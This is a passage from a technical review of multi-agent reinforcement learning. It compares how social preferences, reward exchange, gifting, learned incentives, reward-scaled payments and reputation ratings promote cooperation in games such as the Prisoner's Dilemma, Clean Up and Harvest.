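The prosocial agent always prefers to cooperate, by 3 to 2.5 if its partner cooperates and by 2.5 to 1 if its partner defects. Two such agents get 3 each, but against a selfish partner the prosocial agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5. More training won't correct this, because the prosocial agent's objective is higher for that outcome (2.5) than for mutual defection (1). A designer who cares only about the pair's total might accept the result, since the total is 5 instead of the 2 from mutual defection, but a designer responsible for just the prosocial agent probably would not.

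With a weaker preference, an agent's best response can be to do the opposite of its partner. If the partner's reward has a weight of 0.3 and the agent's own has 0.7, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.5, more than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 1.5, more than the 1 for defecting. The agent prefers to cooperate regardless of what its partner does only if the weight on the partner's reward exceeds 0.4.

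Inequity aversion turns the game into a Stag Hunt. The agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector, which protects it from exploitation. But cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than 87.5% of the time, so two untrained agents would probably learn to defect. If the agent is not penalized for earning less than its partner, the threshold falls to 67%.

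### Social preferences in longer games

In a game with many steps, agents earn rewards at different times. If two agents take turns eating apples, one of them is ahead by a full apple at every step, even though they share equally. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compare running sums that fade over time:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

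Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. With γλ = 0.9, the two agents' running sums settle close together, at about 5.3 for the one that has just eaten and 4.7 for the other.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write three common preferences as terms that an agent adds to its reward at each step. For agent i in a group of N, with ē for the average running sum of the other agents, the terms are:

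- **Prosocial reward:** α × ē
- **Social value orientation:** α × (cos φ × eᵢ + sin φ × ē)
- **Inequity aversion:** −α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents j. In the last formula, α is the weight on having less than another agent, and β is the weight on having more. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this form of inequity aversion in 1999 to describe people.

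Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how an agent weighs its own outcome against those of others. It is expressed as an angle φ, from 0° for an agent that counts only its own outcome to 45° for one that weighs both equally. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different orientations and found that mixed populations developed more general, better-performing policies than uniform ones. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) applies social value orientation to current rewards rather than a running sum of them.

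*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses this name for a different formula. It calculates the angle that the agents' rewards form, arctan(ē/eᵢ), and subtracts a penalty for that angle's distance from a target. With a target of 45°, neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is penalised, because both divide the reward equally. This version penalises inequality, as inequity aversion does, while the version in the list above rewards an agent for others' gains.

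### Being ahead in Clean Up, being behind in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, their version of Commons Harvest. In both games, agents could fire a beam that reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The strongest results came with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead. The smaller weight still matters because it multiplies a running sum of rewards. With γλ = 0.9, an agent that eats an apple at every step builds up a sum of 10. If the others eat nothing, it loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per step, half the value of each apple.

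In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead produced cooperation. When all five agents had it, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than groups of selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. Aversion to being behind gave no benefit, because fining an agent that eats doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) finds that human players face the same kind of dilemma in Clean Up, since each gains by leaving the cleaning to the others.

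The results were reversed in Harvest, where aversion to being behind helped much more than aversion to being ahead. A single agent averse to being behind was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable, while aversion to being ahead helped only slightly even when all five agents had it.

That agent has no particular reason to save apples. If it has eaten nothing and one of the other four has a running sum of 10, it loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 per step. Firing the beam reduces its own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's sum to −40, which removes the penalty. Agents that harvest too fast get fined, so they learn to harvest more slowly.

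With this kind of cooperation, each hit reduces the group's reward by the equivalent of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient. The number of apples eaten improved much more than the return after fines.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples immediately, while the loss is spread over hundreds of later steps and shared with everyone. To learn restraint from the task reward alone, it would have to connect that loss to its much earlier actions. Inequity aversion produces a penalty within a few steps, either directly, because the agent has earned more than others, or through a fine from an agent that has earned less.

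Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalty for being ahead in Clean Up and the penalty for being behind in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both games.

If the penalty worked only by changing which outcomes the agents value, it should still have discouraged defection when delayed, though somewhat less because of discounting. The result therefore suggests that inequity aversion helps largely by solving a temporal credit assignment problem. But a delayed penalty can also discourage the wrong action, because it falls on whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. The test shows that the signal has to be timely, but not that timing would be enough without the concern for inequality.

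Hughes and colleagues also give a simple model of the short-term payoffs. Suppose defecting pays d, cooperating pays c, which is less, and a share f of a large group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by f(d − c). With a weight of β on that lead, its payoff is

d − βf(d − c)

This is below c when βf exceeds 1. With β = 2, cooperation can sustain itself once more than half the group cooperates. Aversion to being ahead therefore works only if early learning happens to produce enough cooperators. According to Hughes and colleagues, it does in Clean Up but not in Harvest.

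### When agents have unequal opportunities

An inequity-averse agent treats any gap in reward as a sign that somebody is defecting. This inference can be wrong when agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison and prisoner 2 has five years added to every sentence for an earlier conviction.

| | Prisoner 2 cooperates | Prisoner 2 defects |
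|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Prisoner 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Prisoner 2 is behind in every outcome. Defecting shortens its sentence by one year and narrows the gap by three, so an aversion to being behind gives it a stronger reason to defect. Prisoner 1 is always ahead and can narrow the gap by cooperating. If its aversion to being ahead has a weight above one third, it cooperates whatever prisoner 2 does. Inequity aversion then leads to the outcome where prisoner 1 cooperates and prisoner 2 defects.

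The main correction from Demir and colleagues is to measure each agent against its own range:

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

In the example, each prisoner now scores 0.67 if both cooperate and 0.33 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 1 and its partner 0. Their scores differ only when exactly one of them defects. If the weight on being ahead exceeds 1, each prisoner's best response to a cooperator is to cooperate.

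Demir and colleagues also give each agent its own multiplier for the social term, which is larger for agents that have an advantage. A further change lets agents learn about one another's rewards locally.

The experiments tested the corrected methods in Coins and Harvest, with ten runs per setting. In Coins, two agents earn a reward for any coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other's colour reduces the other agent's reward by more than the taker gains. In one version, a coin was worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. Selfish learners took every coin and ended with an average return near zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but with the correction both agents learned faster and collected only coins of their own colour.

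The Harvest test had ten agents, five of which earned 1.5 per apple and five 0.5. The beam in this version removed its target from the map for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. With the angle penalty, the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward ones with the beam, since this narrowed the gap in reward. The corrected versions removed this difference and also did better when agents differed in abilities such as beam width.

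These experiments tested all three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. The multipliers also need tuning. In Coins with inequity aversion they were 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one, and part of the improvement may come from choosing them well. The range reflects only what an agent has already experienced, so an agent whose running sum has never exceeded 2 counts as fully successful at 2, even if better opportunities would have given it 10.

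### Combining altruism with fairness

Prosocial reward raises others' outcomes without regard to how evenly the group divides them, while inequity aversion can reduce a gap by making everyone poorer. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared online in July 2026, combine the two concerns in one formula:

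u = (α × ownᵖ + (1 − α) × other'sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here α measures selfishness and p controls fairness. At p = 1, the formula is a weighted average with no preference for equality. Lower values of p give the smaller reward more influence. (The paper says that the preference for equality disappears at p = 0, but by its own formula this happens at p = 1.) The inputs are the returns agents earn from the current step onwards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples it eats later.

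Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3, which gives the partner more weight than the agent, with p = 0.2 in Clean Up and p = 0.6 in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, being the only cooperator at p = 0.2 is worth 0.7⁵ × 5 ≈ 0.84, slightly less than the 1 for mutual defection, so the agent defects against a defector. It still cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate more than about 5% of the time. At p = 0.6, being the only cooperator is worth about 2.8, so the agent cooperates even with a defector, which can then exploit it.

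The main test was Clean Up with two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times.

| Training objective | Collective reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 |

Agents that learned from the average reward had no conflict of interest, but in every run one of them cleaned and the other only ate. Removing that conflict was therefore not enough to get both agents to clean. When the beam worked normally, the combined preference led both to clean in 6 of 10 runs.

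In Clean Up, increasing the altruism setting alone raised the total amount of cleaning, but at the extreme the agents divided both the work and the apples very unevenly. Increasing the fairness setting alone made the division more even and left the total amount of cleaning about the same.

In two-agent Harvest, the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. This comparison is weaker because Wei and colleagues trained all the methods with the same random seed. With five agents, fairness helped only at an extreme setting, and it didn't fully stop overharvesting. Equality is easy to reach in Harvest because agents earn about the same when they all strip the patches.

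### Estimating how another agent is doing

Most of these methods need the other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues estimate those rewards instead. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation, then applies that model to another agent's observations and actions. Once an agent in Escape Room has left through the door and received a reward of 10, its model predicts the same reward for another agent that reaches the open door.

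An agent that only cleans would soon stop seeing apple rewards, and its model might no longer recognise them. Mohamed and colleagues therefore store each agent's own rewarded experiences and continue training the model on them. They also keep the social preference off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

An agent can use the estimates in two ways. It can add the social term to its reward, as in the earlier methods, or it can leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce its actions, so that an action gains credit if the other agents then did better than expected. Inequity aversion worked best when added to the reward, while the prosocial preference generally worked better the second way.

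The reward version can also use a look-ahead, which adds what an agent expects to earn later from the other's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is, because the apples haven't grown yet.

The table shows the group's total return, followed by the lowest return of any agent, both averaged over eight runs not used to choose the settings. Among the agents with estimates, the prosocial ones used them in the update, and the inequity-averse ones used them in the reward with the look-ahead.

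| Social preference | Escape Room, 5 agents | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3; −0.25 | 248; 5 | 211; 28 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0; −1 | 1,530; 0 | 657; 0.6 |
| Prosocial, estimates | 15.7; −1 | 1,286; 83 | 416; 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0; −1 | 964; 96 | −1,935; −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates | 17.0; −1 | 1,353; 252 | 271; 0.3 |

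In Escape Room, three of the five agents have to hold the lever so that the other two can leave, which gives a maximum total reward of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to do this. When an agent's help is decisive, pulling lowers its own reward by 1 but earns two others 10 each, which raises the average reward of the other four by 5. Ignoring the running sum, a weight above 0.2 on that average is enough to give a prosocial agent a reason to pull.

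The same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent track everyone's estimated returns over past episodes and give less weight to its own gains if it had been ahead. Every agent then left through the door in some episodes, and even the agent with the lowest return came out positive, but the total return fell by about a quarter. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. With five agents, each pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35, and exactly three pulled only 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently.

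In Clean Up, prosocial agents with true rewards produced many apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got no apples. A preference that only adds up others' rewards does not penalize this inequality. Inequity-averse agents with estimates produced 12% fewer apples, and each got about a fifth of them.

They also did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. But only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, so this doesn't mean that estimates are better than true rewards. Without the look-ahead, they produced about half as much, less than the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that is eating seem too much better off than one that is cleaning, but they didn't test this directly.

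In Commons Harvest, production was highest when agents saw true rewards. Prosocial agents that saw them ate 657 apples in total, but one agent ate about 560 of these. The other six averaged 16 each, compared with about 30 per agent in the selfish group, so their restraint mostly benefited one agent. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended far below zero because in some runs they kept firing at one another.

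Prosocial agents with estimates produced twice as much as the selfish group and, on average, ate their apples four times as late in the episode. They also divided the apples more evenly than the prosocial agents with true rewards. But their poorest agent got 8.5 apples, while the poorest agent in the selfish group got 28.

A control run by Mohamed and colleagues makes the result harder to interpret. They trained agents whose extra term contained only their own running sum, so these agents ignored the others. They ate 302 apples, and the poorest agent got 31. They also had the highest Nash welfare of any group. This measure is close to a geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it is high only if production is high and no agent is left with very little. A fairly even division in this game is therefore not evidence of a social preference, and part of any gain over selfish agents may come from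 rescaling each agent's own reward. The control agents produced less than the prosocial agents with estimates, so rescaling probably doesn't explain all of the prosocial agents' restraint.

### How much private information do agents need?

A common objection to social preferences is that they require information agents wouldn't have outside a simulation. For example, a car from one manufacturer can't read the reward of a car from another. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe the running sums of all the others' rewards at every step, and the combined preference from Wei and colleagues also uses everyone's rewards. The objection matters less if one designer trains all the agents in a simulator, because the rewards are available there.

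Demir and colleagues reduce the requirement by letting an agent learn normalised running sums only from agents it can see, which also pass on the latest values they have for agents further away. The corrected methods performed well in Harvest with this local information. But agents still have to disclose their own running sums, and a selfish agent might report less than it earned so that inequity-averse neighbours share more with it.

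Self-referenced preferences don't require other agents to report their rewards, but training does require access to what those agents observe and do. This access can be hard to get when, for example, the other agents are cars from another manufacturer. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

In a test with partial views, each agent saw only a 15 by 15 window of the map. The reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, and prosocial agents using them still produced about 1,280 apples in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead produced none, because the look-ahead gave wrong values to positions it had to evaluate from another agent's small window. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also cut their harvest to zero, so the reward estimates did not cause the failure.

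The estimates also assume that other agents earn reward for the same events. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption in Clean Up, where an apple was worth 2 to two of the agents and 1 to the other three. The poorest agent still did better with estimates than with true rewards, for example 224 against 117 under inequity aversion. But even the agents that could see the true rewards didn't adjust to the difference in value, so the test can't show whether wrong estimates would mislead agents that do adjust. The method doesn't cover agents that earn reward for entirely different events.

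### Can a selfish agent exploit them?

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states the other main objection, that rational agents will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. When exploited this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial agent gets 0 while its partner gets 5. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents that are averse to being ahead are "quite exploitable", because the method needs nearly everyone in the group to have the same preference.

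Aversion to being behind offers some protection against free riders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it makes cooperating with a defector less attractive, and in Harvest a single agent with this aversion could police the other four. But this protection relies on fines that greatly reduce the group's reward, and the aversion didn't help in Clean Up. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

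The newer experiments provide little direct evidence on exploitation. Wei et al., Demir et al. and Mohamed et al. gave every agent in a group the same kind of preference, so none tested what happens when a selfish agent joins.

The usual response is to make cooperation conditional. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent isn't cooperating. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) cites a 2018 method of this kind by Lerer and Peysakhovich. The method extends tit-for-tat to longer games by learning a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then switching between them according to the partner's behaviour. The cooperative policy learns from the sum of all the agents' rewards, so the cooperation still comes from a social preference, while switching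 to the defecting policy limits the harm from a partner who defects.

Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always defects, an unconditional cooperator gets 0. An agent that switches to defection after the first round gets 9, which is 1 less than if it had defected throughout. With another conditional cooperator, the same agent gets 30. Defection is harder to recognise in Clean Up, because an agent eating apples may be free-riding or may have just come back from cleaning the river.

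## Can agents pay one another to cooperate?

Agents can pay the agent that does the work instead of defecting against a free rider. In Clean Up, for example, the agents that eat apples could pass some of their reward to the agent that cleans the river. A payment moves reward from one agent to another, whereas a social preference makes an agent value its partner's reward without receiving any of it.

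### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

The simplest scheme is for all agents to agree in advance to share a fixed part of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call this reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

s × its own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards

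The exchange doesn't change the group's total. At s = 1 nobody shares anything, and at s = 1/n every agent gets the same amount.

The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward before exchange | Agent's reward after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5s |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5(1 − s) |
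| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

If its partner cooperates, an agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when 3 ≥ 5s, so the share s that it keeps can be at most 0.6. If its partner defects, the condition is 5(1 − s) ≥ 1, so s can be at most 0.8. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. Here it is 0.6, the stricter of the two limits. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, the level would rise to 0.75, because agents would gain less by defecting.

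For two agents, the formula is the same as Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial objective with α = 1 − s, so in a simulator agents would learn the same behaviour from either. But with s = 0.6, an agent that cooperates with a defector ends up with 2 and the defector keeps 3, whereas under the prosocial objective they end up with 0 and 5.

### The self-interest level in longer games

Clean Up and Commons Harvest have no payoff table from which to calculate the level, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They first trained without any sharing, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. Willis and colleagues then lowered s step by step and continued training, to see when these selfish agents would start to cooperate. The table shows the group's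 total reward, averaged over five seeds, for values of s near the turning point.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimate is the largest s whose total is not statistically worse than the best total. It is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.25, an agent gains twice as much from an apple it eats as from an apple another agent eats.

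The difference between the two games depends on the significance threshold. In Clean Up, the result for s = 0.29 was worse than the best result (p = 0.06), which counts as significant at the 0.1 threshold Willis and colleagues used. At the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate. The estimate also depends on how well the agents learn. In Commons Harvest, even the best group of seven collected less than a single agent had collected alone.

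In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total reward. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, and eating either makes more of that colour grow. Eating green mushrooms was better even for a selfish agent, because the others later ate the new green ones too. Agents trained in the full group from the start didn't discover this and ate almost only red ones. Their apparent selfishness came from a failure to learn, which payments didn't fix.

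Reward exchange can also support specialists. In a recorded run of Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full time and ate no apples. If the other six each ate an equal share of the 4,613 apples and all agents exchanged rewards at s = 0.25, the cleaner would receive 577 and each of the others 673. With only a social preference, the cleaner's task return would be zero.

### Gifts

Agents can also decide from moment to moment whether to give. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Harvest with ten agents. Each agent had one beam that removed other agents for 25 steps and another that gave away a reward of 1, split among all the agents it reached. The versions differed in who bore the cost:

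- **Zero-sum gifts:** the giver loses 1.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode, which it can't keep for itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent can give away 1 more for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents became greedy after about 1,500 episodes of training and stripped the orchard. They recovered about 2,000 episodes later, after learning to use the first beam to limit the number of active harvesters. Groups with either kind of budget collapsed in the same way. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a small dip and reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others. All the groups ended at about the same level.

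Much of this benefit was a side effect. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, including gifts. When giving lowers an agent's own reward, it can avoid the loss by removing the others from range, so it learns to aim the first beam before the apples run short. Agents with a budget lose no reward by giving, so they don't get this early practice.

Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams, all the groups eventually overharvested, but agents trained with zero-sum gifts did so more slowly and sometimes left isolated apples to regrow. In all three versions, however, agents gradually stopped giving. An agent does better by accepting gifts and giving none.

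### Payments that account for the recipient's learning

Giving is hard to learn as an ordinary action because its benefit comes late. The recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, but the learning method credits the giver's action only with rewards from the same episode.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that sees what the other agents do and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats the following steps:

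1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient adds the payments to its task reward.
2. Each recipient changes its policy parameters from θ to θ̂ = θ + βg. Here β is the learning rate and g is the direction that increases its total reward, including payments.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts the parameters η of its incentive function to increase its own task return in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

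For the last step, the giver needs to know how its payments affected its own return J. The chain rule gives

dJ/dη = Σ (dθ̂/dη) × (dJ/dθ̂)

summed over the recipients. The first factor is the effect of the payments on a recipient's new policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on the giver.

For example, suppose one agent in Escape Room heads for the door while the other pulls the lever with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1, so a payment of x from the first agent raises the second agent's reward for pulling to x − 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new probability of pulling is 0.2 + 0.1(x − 1), which is 0.1 without a payment and 0.3 with a payment of 2. The first agent gets 10 if the lever is pulled and −1 if it isn't, so the payment raises its expected return after the update from 0.1 to 2.3. The expected payment, at the original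 probability of 0.2, is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

If the recipient's learning rate is 0.01, the same payment raises the giver's return by only 0.22. If payments count in full against the giver's return, the giver then learns to pay less, even though continued payments would eventually lead the recipient to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues describe this as an open problem, since the cost can drive payments to zero before their effect on the recipient becomes measurable.

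LIO came close to the best possible total reward in Escape Room, which is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and 10 − 2 = 8 with three. Each result covers 20 runs. Agents that could not reward one another ended with negative totals because they either stayed put or went straight for the door. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. A version of LIO in which agents estimate one another's policies from observed behaviour also solved both games, though more slowly.

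In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs, the two collected far more than inequity-averse agents did, and nearly as much as a centrally trained pair.

### When the scale of rewards changes

A payment large enough to make agents cooperate may be too small if rewards grow. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, agents pay one another a token of fixed value. (Its abbreviation, MATE, is also the name of the unrelated method that uses assistance rewards.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the best choice. If every payoff is ten times as large, the token must be worth at least 10.

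*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) bases the payment on differences in reward, so it grows along with the rewards. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour reduces its own reward by the lowest reply it has sent.

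Suppose a defector reports 5 to a cooperator that has averaged 0. The reply is 0 − 5 = −5, which swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. If the cooperator has averaged 3, the reply is only −2, and a single defection earns 3, the same as cooperating. The method therefore penalises repeated defection more than a single lapse.

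Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs per setting. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and the fixed token did about equally well in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training, for example by raising it gradually to five times its original size or starting it at ten times. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation except for brief dips when the scale came close to zero. The fixed token maintained cooperation only in Harvest under the gradual increase, and LIO only in Coins with four agents.

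Some of these comparisons were easy to win. LIO's payments were capped at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, too little to outweigh the gain from defecting once it grew from 1 to 10. The inequity-averse agents were at a disadvantage even before the scale changed. Mutual cooperation in this game gives each agent −1, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Altmann and colleagues penalized being ahead with a weight of 0.05, so by their payoff table a lone defection is worth 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, still better than −1. The weight would have to exceed one third to make a lone defection worse than mutual cooperation.

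### Reputation as a multiplier

In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) use ratings instead of payments. Their method, LR2, places 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, an agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and they then rate it between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Its reputation P is a running average of these ratings, and it learns from

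environmental reward × (β + (1 − β)P)

Suppose β = 0.5, two cooperators each get a reward of 1 from their interaction, and a defector gets 1.3 from each cooperator. With four cooperating neighbours, an agent gets 4 by cooperating and 5.2 by defecting. A reputation of 0.75 reduces the cooperator's reward to 3.5, while a reputation of 0.1 reduces the defector's to 2.86, so cooperating gives the higher reward.

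The formula has the opposite effect when rewards are negative. A cooperator surrounded by defectors loses reward, and a bad reputation reduces that loss.

The agents learn to rate one another much as LIO agents learn whom to reward, by tracing a rating's effect through the neighbour's next update. Each agent's ratings are meant to increase what it earns from a neighbour relative to its average over all four neighbours. The printed formula adds up these four differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them separately. Agents also get a penalty for disagreeing with other raters. A small penalty led to more cooperation than no penalty or a large one.

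Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that see only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that see reputations but whose rewards don't include them. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training, averaged over five runs. The numbers in brackets are the payoffs for a lone defector and a lone cooperator. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

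| Game | Past actions only | Reputation seen | Reputation in the reward (LR2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Stag Hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag Hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the Stag Hunt, seeing reputations was almost enough for agents to cooperate, since an agent only needs to know that its neighbours are likely to do the same. In the harder Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cooperated only when reputation also changed their reward. Cooperators formed clusters on the grid, which helped them hold out against defectors. A population without fixed neighbours might not cooperate as readily.

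### Who funds the payment?

In reward exchange and zero-sum gifting, the giver loses the full amount it gives. With a fixed gifting budget, the designer supplies the reward instead, so ten agents with budgets of 40 each can add 400 to the group's reward per episode even if no apples grow.

LIO is a less clear case. The recipient's policy learns from payments as reward, but the giver's policy never learns from the cost of making them. That cost affects only the incentive function, and a designer can give it any weight. Altmann and colleagues ran LIO with a weight of 0.001, so a payment of 2 counted as 0.002. Yang and colleagues measured success by task reward, which payments can't inflate, but their results don't show that agents would still pay if they bore the whole cost. In the two-agent Escape Room, the giver would still gain after bearing the whole cost, because a payment of slightly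 more than 1 gets the other agent to pull the lever and the open door is worth 10.

In DRIVE with two agents, the cooperator gains exactly what the defector loses. With more agents, the amounts no longer match. If a defector gets 5 and two neighbours have averaged 0, the defector loses 5 once but each neighbour gains 5, so the exchange raises the total reward by 5. In LR2, the reward that an agent loses through a bad reputation goes to no one.

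### What holds an agent to the agreement?

Willis and colleagues assume that agents sign a contract, and suggest that fishing nations could use one to exchange part of their profits. They don't test what happens if one party stops paying.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with s = 0.6, suppose agent 1 keeps sharing 40% of its reward while agent 2 shares nothing. Agent 1 now benefits only from its own reward, so it defects, even though it is the one sharing. Agent 2 gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 if it cooperates and 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 if it defects, so it cooperates. Agent 1 ends up with 3 and agent 2 with 2, both more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection without sharing.

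Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. They prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. The cooperator's task reward was then about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual defection, so it was better off only if the payments exceeded 1 per round. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from using payments to exploit others.

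DRIVE relies on defectors to report their own gains. A defector that stays silent keeps its 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But a defector that earns more than its neighbours would receive only negative replies, so it would lose nothing by staying silent. They acknowledge in their appendix that the method can't punish an agent that always defects and never reports. All the agents in their experiments followed the protocol.

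LR2 has a similar weakness. A bad reputation matters only because the designer built reputation into the agent's objective. An agent trained with β = 1 ignores its reputation and keeps the full reward for defecting.

### Can recipients collect without cooperating?

Under reward exchange, an idle agent gets the same share of the others' apples as one that cleans the river. An agent's only incentive to clean is that this increases the number of apples to share. At s = 0.25 with seven agents, an agent keeps 0.25 of each apple it eats and receives 0.125 of each apple another agent eats. Cleaning is therefore worthwhile only if the others eat more than two extra apples for each apple the cleaner gives up.

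Gifts in Harvest were even less selective, because the beam rewarded everyone in range and the agents couldn't tell one another apart. Lupu and Precup draw on evolutionary biology to argue that stable giving requires a way to identify cheaters. They note that learning a different gifting policy for every other agent would not work in large groups.

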